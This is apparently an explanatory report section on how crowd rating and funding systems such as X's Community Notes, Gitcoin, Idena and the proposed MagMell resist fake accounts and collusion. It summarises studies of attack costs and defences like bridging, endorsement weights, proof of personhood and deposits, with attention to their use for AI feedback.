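rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the baseline for all ratings, i_u is the rater's leniency and i_n is the note's quality. The last term measures how well the rater's viewpoint, f_u, matches the note's, f_n. Both are positions on a single line, which usually corresponds to political leaning. The model predicts a higher rating when they have the same sign and a lower one when they have opposite signs.

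The program estimates viewpoints and note quality from the recorded ratings alone. It finds the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on quality is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so the program attributes support to a shared viewpoint where possible. A note appears in public only if its quality is at least 0.40 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5.

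Suppose that 60 people, about the average number, rate each of three notes. Half of the possible raters have a viewpoint of 0.5 and half have −0.5. The baseline and everyone's leniency are both 0.17, so a helpful rating leaves 0.66 for the other terms to explain, and an unhelpful one leaves −0.34. With the raters' values held fixed, the model gives these results:

| Note | Raters at 0.5 | Raters at −0.5 | Quality | Viewpoint | Shown? |
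|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 helpful | 10 not helpful | 0.18 | 0.87 | No |
| B | 25 helpful, 5 not | 25 helpful, 5 not | 0.43 | 0 | Yes |
| C | 60 helpful | None | 0.28 | 0.69 | No |

Notes A and B both have 50 helpful ratings and 10 unhelpful ones, but the division between the two sides explains most of note A's support. Note C has unanimous support from one side. Its quality stays below 0.30 no matter how many more people at 0.5 rate it helpful, so adding similar accounts can't get it shown.

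Accounts without a clear viewpoint are harder to discount. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that the penalty keeps a new rater's viewpoint close to zero until there are enough ratings to estimate it. The model therefore treats newcomers as neutral and attributes nearly all their support to the note's quality. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty on quality has the same effect as about nine extra ratings of zero. In the example, 14 helpful ratings from neutral accounts would raise an otherwise unrated note to 0.66 × 14/(14 + 9), or just over 0.40.

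### A minority of dishonest raters

Nobody knows the true quality of real notes, so Truong and colleagues ran X's code on artificial ratings, where they set each note's quality themselves and could therefore count the code's mistakes. The data had 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with 1.8 million ratings distributed as unevenly as on X. Even with honest raters, the code hid at least 30% of the helpful notes. It hid only 1.3% in a smaller test where every rater rated every note, so most of the errors came from the shortage of ratings.

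The researchers then added bad raters, who rated helpful notes as if they were unhelpful and otherwise behaved normally. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, even without coordinating, the program hid every helpful note and showed only unhelpful ones.

X's code tries to filter out such people by removing raters whose ratings match the final decisions less than two thirds of the time. This worked well while bad raters made up less than about 10% of the total. Near 12%, they had shifted the decisions so far that their own ratings looked accurate, so the filter stopped working.

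Bad raters could also target only the notes that leaned one way. If they made up about 20% of all raters, they could hide all the helpful notes on that side without affecting the other. A share of between 5% and 19% was enough to hide nine tenths of the targeted notes, depending on how polarized the honest raters were and which notes those raters chose to rate.

These figures describe only X's core algorithm. According to the study's code page, osome-iu's *Vulnerabilities of X's Community Notes to rater bias and manipulation*, the artificial notes have no text or detailed tags, so parts of the system that use them don't apply. The simulated attackers also knew every note's true quality, which real attackers would have to guess. X's data from June 2025 contained 1.15 million raters, so an attack on all notes, which requires 12% of raters, would take about 138,000 of them. A political movement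 might manage that, but one person with fake accounts would find it hard.

### Accounts that pose as opponents

Someone with only a few accounts could instead fake agreement between the two sides. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulation with X's code and real ratings. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at X's parent company, xAI.

The attack works because the program infers viewpoints from past ratings, so an account can acquire a viewpoint by rating earlier notes as someone who holds it would. If one person controls accounts on both sides and they all support the same note, the program counts this as agreement between opponents. In the simulation, 100 fake accounts with 100 ratings each were assigned viewpoints ranging from −0.4 to 0.4.

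Selvam and colleagues then estimated how many added ratings would push each recent note over the 0.40 threshold. The table gives the share of notes that needed fewer than ten.

| Quality before the attack | With viewpoints the fake accounts reached | With viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all notes under the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

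In the study's headline result, attackers could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold. That figure requires more extreme viewpoints than the fake accounts reached in the simulation, so 7.0% is better supported. The attack mainly helps mediocre notes, since notes that raters had clearly rejected, with a quality below −0.05, never crossed the threshold with so few ratings.

The researchers also found that, because of a flaw in the formula itself, rating a note unhelpful can sometimes raise its quality score. The score is the model's prediction of how much support the note would get from people in the middle. If a note's supporters all have similar viewpoints, a rejection by someone with a more extreme viewpoint on the same side changes the model's estimate of how approval varies with viewpoint. The model may then predict more support from the middle.

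Selvam and colleagues estimate that changing one note costs $30.50, with $30 for a month's phone service for ten accounts and 50 cents for the time to cast ten votes. This leaves out the earlier ratings that establish the accounts' viewpoints, which would add $50 at the same five cents each if every account made 100 ratings. Accounts must also be at least six months old. The attack is still far cheaper than running 138,000 accounts, whose phone service would cost about $415,000 a month.

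### X's further protections

The $30.50 estimate covers only the core model. X also looks for accounts that rate in suspiciously similar ways and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. Both checks work better against someone who reuses the same accounts on many notes than against someone who uses ten accounts once. X also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side. This makes manipulation harder for accounts without a clear viewpoint, but accounts posing as both sides can meet the requirement.

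The simulation also ignored what happens after a note appears. A displayed note attracts more raters, who may vote it down again.

X has since deployed another defense, which Selvam and colleagues developed. X asks some contributors to rate particular notes, then recalculates each note's quality from those ratings alone. If the new score differs too much from the original, the note stays hidden. Attackers can still rate any note, but they can't choose which of their accounts X asks. If X asked 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts. The researchers derive that figure from their cost formula, not from attacks on the live system.

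Random selection works best against an attacker with a small share of the accounts. Someone who controls a tenth of all eligible accounts will control about a tenth of a random sample, so the filter still depends on keeping fake accounts scarce.

### How many accounts change a decision?

Laprevotte counted how many notes change status for a given number of coordinated accounts. The test used 10,000 hidden notes that an attacker might promote and 10,000 displayed notes that one might suppress. Established accounts already had a rating history. For new accounts, Laprevotte pessimistically assumed that the attacker could choose which side they appeared to be on.

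| Coordinated accounts, at most | Promoted by new accounts | Promoted by established accounts | Suppressed by new accounts | Suppressed by established accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 13.6% | 24.4% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 24.9% | 39.9% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 4.0% | 48.4% | 66.4% |
| 10 | 32.1% | 18.3% | 69.1% | 82.9% |
| 20 | 69.5% | 66.5% | 84.9% | 92.6% |

Suppressing a note is much easier than promoting one. A single established account could hide almost a quarter of the displayed notes, while five such accounts could promote only 4% of the hidden ones. Many displayed notes barely qualify, so a few votes can hide them, just as a few votes can reorder nearly tied models on Chatbot Arena. In Laprevotte's version of the model, the median quality of notes that X displayed was 0.416, just above the threshold.

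Laprevotte had to rebuild the core algorithm, and the rebuilt version approved only 59.7% of the notes that X's core had published. It leaves out requested ratings and X's filters for tags and careless raters. According to Selvam and colleagues, X also lets the scores of some displayed notes fall to 0.39 before hiding them. With margins this thin, even a difference of 0.01 could keep many notes visible. The percentages therefore show how sensitive the formula is, not how often an attack on X would succeed.

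The study's main proposal is to publish a note when its evidence is at least as strong as that behind five notes that X has already published. The comparison covers support and opposition on each side, the number of raters on each side, and how many of them hold strong views. The note must also still qualify after one more strongly negative rating. Used alongside the core algorithm, this rule cut the share of notes that one established account could suppress from 24.4% to 5.6%. But it raised the share that five such accounts could promote from 4.0% to 17.7%, because a note now had two ways to qualify.

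Laprevotte also tested a stricter version, in which a note must still qualify after losing one supporter. Five accounts could then promote 11.9%, but the rule added 19,927 notes, instead of 35,945, to those X had published. Thresholds that make false notes harder to promote also keep honest notes hidden for longer.

*The trust consensus paradox*, from ISD, a think tank that studies online disinformation, reports that accurate, well-sourced notes about politically charged events often went unpublished. Helpful notes appeared a median of more than 15 hours after the misleading post, when most people who would ever see the post had already seen it. For AI feedback, a similar rule would produce the smallest amount of usable data on the questions that divide people most.

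### Giving reliable raters more weight

After accounting for viewpoint, the core model gives every rater the same influence on a note's estimated quality. Goyal and colleagues propose multiplying the quality term by a sensitivity score for each rater, which measures how closely that person's ratings follow note quality after the same adjustment. This gives more influence to people whose ratings follow quality closely and less to people who vote at random or purely by party.

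They tested this on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. Most weights changed little. The lowest 1% of raters had at most 0.48 times the normal influence, and the highest 1% had at least 1.45 times. The new model needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the old one's accuracy, measured by how close each model's early scores were to its own later ones. A model that quickly reached a wrong answer would also do well on that measure, but in artificial data with known quality, the new model also made smaller errors when bad raters were present.

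The researchers also replaced the ratings of some real accounts with partisan votes, random votes or constant praise. With 1,000 altered accounts, their average weight fell to 0.475, against 1.001 for honest raters. With 100,000, it was 0.615 against 1.123. A randomly chosen honest rater had a higher weight than a randomly chosen altered one about 96% of the time in the first case and 97% in the second.

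Goyal and colleagues describe this as protection against naive attacks, with no guarantee against strategic raters. An account could still earn weight honestly and then misuse it, as the sellers did in the simulated markets. Having to earn weight makes each attack account more work to prepare, but two accounts that have earned it may still belong to the same person.

### Discounting people who share connections

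Another way to bridge is to look at people's connections instead of their opinions. The best-documented case is Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform that adds money from a shared pool to donations for open-source software and other public goods. Its original formula, quadratic funding, sets a project's total at

(√c₁ + √c₂ + √c₃ + …)²

where each c is one donor's contribution. If one person gives $100, the total is $100. If 100 people give $1 each, it is $10,000, of which $9,900 is subsidy. The formula rewards broad support, but one person with 100 fake accounts can claim the same subsidy. In practice, Gitcoin scales all the subsidies to fit the pool, so that money comes from other projects.

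*Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) describes the replacement, connection-oriented quadratic funding, which calculates the subsidy from pairs of groups instead of pairs of people. For each pair, the program adds up the donations from people who belong only to the first group, then does the same for people who belong only to the second. It multiplies the two sums and takes the square root. If a donor belongs to several groups, the program divides their donation among those groups.

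If the 100 fake accounts all belong to one group, there is no second group to pair it with, and the subsidy is zero. If they pass as ten separate groups of ten, there are 90 ordered pairs, each worth √(10 × 10) = 10, so the subsidy is $900. If every account passes as its own group, the subsidy is $9,900 again. The protection depends on how many unrelated groups the attacker can imitate.

Gitcoin has little information about its donors, so it treats everyone who gives to the same project as a group. Attackers could evade this grouping too, by spreading donations across projects so that their accounts look unrelated. That would cost them money, whereas faking a viewpoint on Community Notes only requires submitting ratings.

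Since late 2023, 32 of Gitcoin's 38 funding rounds used the new formula or a mixture of the new and old ones, distributing about $4 million. Miller and colleagues say the new formula weakens some basic fake-account attacks, although that wasn't its main purpose and Gitcoin has other tools against them. They interviewed eight volunteers who helped to run rounds. All eight thought the new formula distributed money better, but one objected that donors who independently recognize the same good projects lose influence for agreeing. Half of the volunteers worried that smaller rewards for publicity would discourage people from taking part.

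Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023), in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, found that two earlier proposals for the discount did not meet the paper's definition of collusion resistance. Under a third, a donation could leave the project's funding unchanged. Their own first formula worked badly in practice, so Gitcoin uses a revised one with weaker mathematical properties.

The same idea can apply to votes. *Plural Voting Model* gives an example with five voters, three of whom know one another. The option with more widely spread support scores 4.56 and the other 3.464. *A Case Study in Plural Governance Design* (Miller, Kanich and Weyl, 2024) suggests also using connection discounts for decisions about AI alignment. But *Plural Voting*, a guide from RadicalxChange, which promotes the method, says the method still depends on checks that every participant is a separate person.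 Without those checks, fake accounts with no visible connections look like ideal independent voters.

### Combining bridging with endorsement weights

Bridging discounts a large group that votes the same way, even if its members are real people who vouch for one another, but an attacker can use past ratings to fake disagreement. Endorsements make accounts harder to obtain, but they don't stop a trusted group from voting as a bloc.

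A simple combination would multiply each rating's term in the Community Notes calculation by the rater's endorsement weight. Suppose a note has ten honest raters on each side, at viewpoints of 0.5 and −0.5, and eight on each side find it helpful. Ten fake accounts then all rate it helpful, with the same values as in the earlier example.

| Added ratings | Quality |
|---|---|
| None | 0.32 |
| Ten fakes on one side, full weight | 0.39 |
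| Five fakes on each side, full weight | 0.41 |
| Five fakes on each side, one tenth of full weight | 0.33 |

The fakes get the note over the threshold by posing as both sides, but they come close even when they all pose as one side. Bridging strongly discounts one-sided support when a note has no other support, but discounts it much less when honest people on both sides already like the note. In this example, low endorsement weights protect the note better than the bridging rule does, as long as the fakes' total weight is limited, as it is in a seeded score.

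Among the systems described here, Tournesol comes closest to combining vouching with a requirement for agreement between opposing groups. Vouches affect its voting weights, and its low quantile prevents a majority from overriding a large minority. But the quantile is calculated only from the scores and weights, so it doesn't reflect whether a video's supporters usually disagree with each other. Goyal and colleagues' weights come from ratings and Gitcoin's groups come from donations, so neither shows what vouching would add. An endorsement network could supply the groups, for example by treating people as connected if their trust comes from the same few endorsers. Fake accounts that depend on one careless member would then count as a single group, and the attacker would need endorsements from separate parts of the network to make them look independent.

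The choice of seeds would matter even more than in an ordinary weighted vote. Suppose honest people on one side hold 90 units of endorsement weight and those on the other hold 10, because most of the seeds belong to the first side. An attacker with 5 units has less than 5% of the total, but would have a third of the smaller side's weight by posing only as members of that side. That is often enough to decide whether the two sides appear to agree. Choosing seeds from both sides would reduce this weakness, but the operators would have to decide what the sides are and find trustworthy people on each.

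## What do proof of personhood and deposits add, and at what cost?

A fake account can pose as an opponent, an outsider or a newcomer because opening it costs almost nothing. Proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to a human who holds no other account in the system, so an attacker who wants 100 accounts has to find 100 people. A deposit system lets anyone open more accounts, but they must put money or reputation at risk for each one.

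*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* suggests comparing schemes by how much each additional account costs an attacker. Ideally, the first account would be free and additional ones would be impossible to buy at any price. The main methods all fall short in different ways.

| Method | Why a second account is hard to get | How attackers get one anyway | What honest people pay |
|---|---|---|---|
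| Official documents | Governments try to register each person once | Forged, stolen or bought documents | People without papers can't join |
| Biometrics | Nobody has a second pair of irises | Fooling the scanner | Nobody can replace a leaked iris pattern |
| In-person meetings | Nobody can attend two meetings at once | Paying other people to attend | Travel, which some can't manage |
| Vouching by verified people | Each member can vouch for only a few others | Careless or paid vouchers | People who know no members can't join |
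| Deposits | Each account puts something at risk | Leaving no proof of misconduct | People with little to spare stay away |

Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020), in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, point out that most systems in which people hold their own digital identity depend on statements signed by trusted third parties, a milder form of the central authority in Douceur's argument. They review schemes that rely instead on people's judgments of one another, where careless endorsements are again a problem.

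### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes how a site could confirm that a user is a person without learning who they are. An issuer, such as a government, checks that an applicant is real and hasn't applied before, then gives them one digital credential. When they join a site, their device proves that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The site sees the same pseudonym on each visit, but each site sees a different one. Neither the sites nor the issuer can use the credential to link a person's activity, even if they compare records.

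The design depends on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or forge modern cryptography, and it currently can't do either. Online checks are weaker because AI can make a realistic selfie of someone holding a matching driving licence, and criminals can buy photographs of real people holding their passports.

Each person can get only one credential from each issuer, but Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers because a single one would have too much power over who can take part. A site that accepts five issuers therefore lets a determined person open five accounts. If 100 attackers did so and 1,000 honest people opened one each, the attackers would have 33% of the accounts, compared with 9% with a single issuer. An issuer could also create credentials for people who don't exist, much as someone who captured an email domain could create seeds on Tournesol.

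If people can easily cancel a credential and get a new one, some will collect several, but if replacement is hard, honest people who lose their phones will also lose access to their accounts.

The largest scheme in the 2024 paper was Worldcoin, which scans irises and had announced 6 million sign-ups by that July. Proof of Humanity had about 17,000 members in 2022. Three of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive co-founded the company that developed Worldcoin, though the paper endorses no particular scheme. Sign-up figures don't show how many people have sold or rented out their accounts, but a smaller scheme provides better evidence on that.

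### Rented people at Idena

Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019, aimed to give each person one account, one vote and one reward. Every one to three weeks, all its members had the same two minutes to solve six picture puzzles, the kind of simultaneous test that Douceur's argument requires. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*, report that bots failed to create fake accounts up to May 2022. By anecdotal estimates, a few quick people could run two accounts, or very rarely three.

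Idena also discouraged people from selling accounts. It locked 20% of an account's earnings as a deposit, and withdrawing the deposit closed the account. A seller who still had the secret key could withdraw the deposit after the sale and leave the buyer with a closed account, so buying one was a bad deal.

Instead, operators had other people solve the puzzles, but controlled the accounts themselves and collected the rewards, which came to between $2 and $14 for about half an hour's work. At best, they paid the people a share. Photographs from one operator in Egypt showed children taking part. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of all accounts, and the three largest controlled about 19%. Members who ran their own accounts had fallen from 62% of the network to 27% in under a year.

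The researchers inferred this control from public records, which showed that accounts in the same group acted simultaneously or one after another and that their earnings went to the operator. Some members may have knowingly handed over their keys for convenience, but the researchers found little sign of the advertising and disputes that such a service would normally produce. They examined only groups that had exceeded 100 accounts at some point, so smaller groups could add to the total. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, so the criticism doesn't come from a rival.

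The 40% is a share of accounts, not votes. From March 2021, a group could register openly and run on one computer, which saved money but left the group with a single vote. In May 2022, groups of more than 15 accounts had 61% of the accounts but only about 2.4% of the votes. Operators accepted having fewer votes because they wanted the rewards. On a leaderboard, where votes are valuable, they would have a strong reason to keep their groups secret.

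Renting people still costs much more than running software. At Idena's rates, renting a person for each of the 696 false votes in the Chatbot Arena example would cost about $1,400 to $9,700, compared with about $440 for the attack without defences. That might deter a hobbyist, but not a company with a product to promote.

### What one account per person doesn't prevent

Verified people can still collude, as Cleo and Dan did in the four-person example, or sell their votes. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if sites don't limit how often people can use a credential. In these farms, people would pass the check and then hand their accounts to software. They recommend periodically checking that the original owner still holds the credential. Idena did this every few weeks, but the operators had the same people solve the puzzles again.

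Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that keeping out bots is easier than keeping out people who act on someone else's instructions. They suggest discounting support from accounts that tend to agree with each other, as bridging does, because proof of personhood does not reveal who makes the decisions.

A person can also let an AI answer for them without selling anything. A site would struggle to notice this, although activity at all hours would be a clue. Adler and colleagues argue that the harm is limited because each person has only one account to hand over. This is a good argument about fraud, which usually needs many accounts under one person's control, but it is weaker for AI feedback, where nobody has to be in control. If 1,000 raters each ask the same assistant which answer is better, the site records 1,000 human preferences that mostly come from one model.

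*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes using cryptography to tie each AI agent to a responsible human. That would help with agents that people declare, but not with raters who copy an assistant's verdict into their own accounts.

### Deposits need proof

A deposit discourages cheating only if cheaters have a good chance of losing it. An attacker who puts down $10 and has a 5% chance of being caught loses 50 cents per account on average. A $200 deposit would raise the expected loss to $10, but few honest volunteers would put down $200 to rate answers. Deposits worked well in the simulated network of AI agents because bad work there left proof, which dishonest ratings rarely do.

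Reputation can serve as a deposit too. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) describes this use in MagMell, a November 2026 design for ranking scientists and their papers on an open network. A member who praises or criticises a paper stakes some of their reputation on that judgment. About one to two years later, the system compares the judgment with how readers outside the member's community have used the paper. The member then gains or loses reputation, and loses more for mistaken criticism than for mistaken praise.

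In one simulation, having to tie up reputation made members more selective about which papers they judged. Members who were indifferent to risk judged 31% of papers instead of all of them, and the share of correct judgments rose from 75% to over 90%. Members who disliked losses judged only about 11%. Prost warns that useful criticism could become a privilege of members with enough reputation to risk losing some, and suggests giving members with less reputation a small allowance of protected criticisms.

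In a second simulation, where praise and criticism also affected what people read, the system could not settle 98% of honest criticisms, so it returned the deposits without gain or loss. Criticised papers had an average of 1.4 independent readers by then, compared with 79 for endorsed papers. A chatbot's answer often has only one reader, so there would be even less evidence for settling disputes about it.

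### Ranking by the lowest signal

MagMell's main defence is to rank authors by the lowest of several signals. One signal measures how much recognition an author's papers get from trusted people. Others measure whether that support comes from outside the author's community, whether the supporters are themselves trusted, and whether the author keeps endorsing them in return. MagMell therefore compares different kinds of evidence, unlike the minimum over seeds described earlier, which compares the same score computed from different seeds.

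The idea comes from treating infections with several drugs at once. A virus that resists one drug gains little if the others still suppress it. Similarly, a trick that raises one signal should be useless if it leaves another low.

In this example, two signals range from 0 to 100. Strength measures how trusted an author's supporters are, and breadth measures how many of them come from other groups. Max, an author, has a strength of 40 and a breadth of 70. He joins a ring of well-trusted friends, and each friend's support raises his strength by 2 but lowers his breadth by 1.

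| Ring members supporting Max | Strength | Breadth | Lowest signal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 70 | 40 | 55 |
| 10 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 20 | 80 | 50 | 50 | 65 |
| 30 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 70 |

If Max's score is the lower of his two signals, he gains at most 20 points, and further support from the ring then lowers his score. If he had started with 50 on both signals, even the first friend would have lowered his score to 49. If his score is the average of the two signals, every new friend raises it.

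Now suppose that Max also has weakly trusted accounts pose as members of other groups. Each of these false outsiders raises his breadth by 2 but lowers his strength by 1. Adding one friend and one false outsider raises both signals by 1, so he can keep raising both by adding more pairs. To stop this, each added account must reduce his reputation by at least half a point, so that he loses at least as much from a pair as he gains.

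Prost proves a general version of this result. If some mixture of tricks raises every signal by more than the mixture costs, the attacker's gain has no limit. Otherwise, the net gain can't exceed the gap between the attacker's highest and lowest honest signals, which is 30 points for Max. The designers have to choose signals and costs that make the tricks expensive or make them damage another signal, because taking the minimum doesn't ensure either.

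The theorem also assumes that each trick always has the same effect, but real signals level off. For small amounts of cheating, Prost proves a more realistic result that depends only on the attacker's weakest signals. People whose weakest signal is easy to inflate have the most reason to cheat, and many of them are newcomers. In simulation, one citation from a ring raised a newcomer's recognition by 1.56 percentile points and an established author's by 0.49.

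### What the simulations found

Prost has specified MagMell but not built it, and every test used artificial data. The table shows how several attacks changed the rank of a newcomer with one strong paper, in percentile points.

| Attack | Ranked by lowest signal | Ranked by average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 AI-generated papers | +3.1 | −10.4 |
| 20 AI-generated papers | −51.4 | −8.0 |
| 20 citations from fake accounts | −60.0 | +14.6 |
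| 400 citations from fake accounts | −61.8 | +42.0 |
| 20 citations from a ring | −48.3 | −15.3 |
| 400 citations from a ring | −61.8 | −10.7 |

Using the lowest signal penalized every attack except the smallest. Using the average rewarded fake accounts but also penalized this newcomer for joining a ring, so the main reason to prefer the lowest signal is its effect on fake accounts. These figures exclude the cost of the attacks.

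This protection made the ranking of honest authors less accurate, because using only the lowest signal ignores useful information in the others. The correlation between rank and true quality was 0.51 with the lowest signal and 0.62 with the average. When recognition was a poor guide to quality, these figures fell to 0.31 and 0.49. The geometric mean, which multiplies the signals and takes a root, reached 0.57 in the main test and also made every tested attack lose rank. Prost therefore doesn't claim to have shown that the lowest signal is better, and still needs to test attackers who choose the best mixture of tricks.

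The checks also lowered the scores of about 7% of honest authors, typically by 37 percentile points. About 5% of honest authors lost at least ten points, enough to trigger human review. Authors with unusual but legitimate habits, such as reading quickly or writing mostly for their own field, faced review 2.7 times as often as others.

A large ring could make itself look normal. Some checks flagged only the most unusual 2% of authors, so they missed most members of a ring that made up 5% of authors. Ring members ranked 34 points above honest authors of the same quality. After Prost added a fixed limit on returned favours, ring members ranked 27 points below those honest authors.

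### Why newcomers start with little

According to Prost's summary, Friedman and Resnick showed that when people can easily get new pseudonyms, a community has to distrust newcomers. If it treats newcomers better than members with bad records, those members will come back under new names. It therefore has to make everyone earn trust slowly, including honest people. An entry fee would also discourage people from starting again, but it would exclude those who can't pay.

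In MagMell, a new account starts at about the 27th percentile, and 23% of honest authors would rank higher if they abandoned their accounts and opened new ones. If new accounts started at the median, about half of honest authors would have this incentive. A lower starting rank would give fewer authors this incentive but make it harder for genuine newcomers to get noticed.

Friedman and Resnick allow one exception, for a free pseudonym that its owner can't replace. A personhood credential would provide roughly this, because a site would recognise a returning member without knowing their name. The site could then give newcomers some weight from the start. Tournesol already gives weight to untrusted accounts, but fake accounts can take most of it. With credentials, an attacker's share would depend on how many people they could recruit or rent.

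### Endorsers who share the penalty

A system can also help newcomers by letting members stake their reputation on them. In MagMell, a member who vouches for someone locks up some reputation for a year and loses it if the newcomer is punished for collusion or fake accounts. Each member can vouch for up to five people a year.

*Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2026) describes a model, RepuLink, in which newcomers start with a reputation based on their endorsers' reputations. If Ada has a reputation of 0.10 and gives a newcomer 20% of her endorsement, the system calculates 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02, then multiplies this by the weight it gives to endorsements as opposed to ratings. With a weight of one half, the newcomer starts at 0.01.

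Later ratings of the newcomer also affect Ada. Bad ratings produce a penalty signal between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 if there are many. Ada's penalty is

penalty = γ × her share of endorsement × penalty signal

where γ is a discount below 1. With γ = 0.5 and a signal of 0.6, she loses 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.06, six times what the newcomer started with. Anyone who endorsed Ada loses a smaller amount. Good ratings produce rewards in the same way. Wu and Konstantinidis report that RepuLink did better than five other trust models on real data.

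The formula has a weakness in an open network, because it adds up all the bad ratings a newcomer receives regardless of who gave them. Fake accounts with no reputation could punish Ada by giving bad ratings to the people she endorses. They could also reward an attacker by giving good ratings to another fake account that the attacker endorsed. A site would have to restrict who can give ratings or weight them by reputation.

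Shared penalties make endorsements more reliable, but they also make members cautious, so outsiders find it harder to get endorsed. If vouching for a good newcomer earns one point and vouching for a bad one loses ten, members can expect to gain only when they are at least 91% sure the newcomer is good. People are rarely that sure about strangers, so they will mostly vouch for friends and colleagues. They also have reason to avoid honest people with unusual habits, whom automatic checks are more likely to flag.

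### Privacy and groupthink

Endorsements reveal whom people trust. When volunteers proposed EigenKarma, which calculates karma separately for each user, a mathematician asked whether a new account could upvote one person and then see whom that person had upvoted. A supporter confirmed that the system would reveal something very similar, which an attacker could use to find a trusted friend to compromise. He didn't expect this to matter in the small communities likely to use the system soon. Another supporter said the developers could make the information hard to extract but couldn't hide it completely, so joining would have to be voluntary and the system would probably leave out negative votes.

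Voluntary membership protects people who refuse to join, but they lose their influence if only members' feedback counts. MagMell would expose even more, since its public record shows which papers each member opened and when. It is meant to let critics use pseudonyms, but Prost has yet to work out how to hold pseudonymous critics responsible for their judgments. Until then, a junior researcher who criticises a senior one has to sign the criticism. Even with personhood credentials, which hide a person's legal identity, colleagues might recognise someone by their pattern of endorsements.

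The mathematician also worried about groupthink. Moderators can silence dissent if their trust decides what everyone sees, and opposing groups may stop seeing each other's posts if each reader's own trust decides. Defenders replied that EigenKarma creates bubbles only when a site uses it to filter posts, and that a site could instead display scores beside people's names. Some thought a protected space was useful against bots or a sudden crowd of newcomers. One argued that separating people who despise each other might reduce conflict.

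These replies work better for a discussion site than for AI feedback. A forum can show scores without filtering anything, and its readers can visit another forum. A developer who uses the scores to weight training data changes the model for all its users, including those who never see the scores.

The last objection was that nobody trusts new users, so their posts can't get through the filter. Defenders suggested an unfiltered page or extra visibility for newcomers. Prost's simulation supports extra visibility. When readers gave 10% of their attention to the least-read papers, the chance that an average newcomer's paper got at least five readers within eight weeks rose from 5% to 51%.

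### Whose views go missing?

Giving poorly connected people less weight biases the results if people's connections are related to their opinions. If poorly connected people had the same opinions as everyone else, it would only make the results less precise. Suppose 800 well-connected people and 200 outsiders compare two chatbot answers, and 45% of the first group and 90% of the outsiders prefer answer A. With equal votes, A wins with 54%. If each outsider has a tenth of the normal weight, A gets 46% and loses, even though nobody has cheated.

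The outsiders could be speakers of a minority language who mostly know one another, or people who have just started using AI. They could also be people with good reasons to stay out of a public network, such as dissidents or employees who fear their employers. Proof of personhood would give some of them a vote that doesn't depend on friends. But Adler and colleagues report that about 850 million people have no official identity document, and a hostile government could deny credentials to its critics.

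People whose views are unusual but correct may also lose influence. Prost simulated excellent researchers whose work went unrecognised for its first year. These researchers took about 70 weeks to reach the median rank, compared with 10 for other excellent newcomers, and were still well behind after two years. Extra visibility got their papers read but didn't speed up recognition. A rater who notices a new kind of error in AI answers before others do could face the same delay.

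Operators can't measure this loss from the weighted feedback alone, because it contains little from the people who are missing. They could ask a random sample of verified people the same questions, count their answers equally and compare the result with the weighted feedback. The sample would have to include people with no endorsements, so operators would need to recruit outside their own network.
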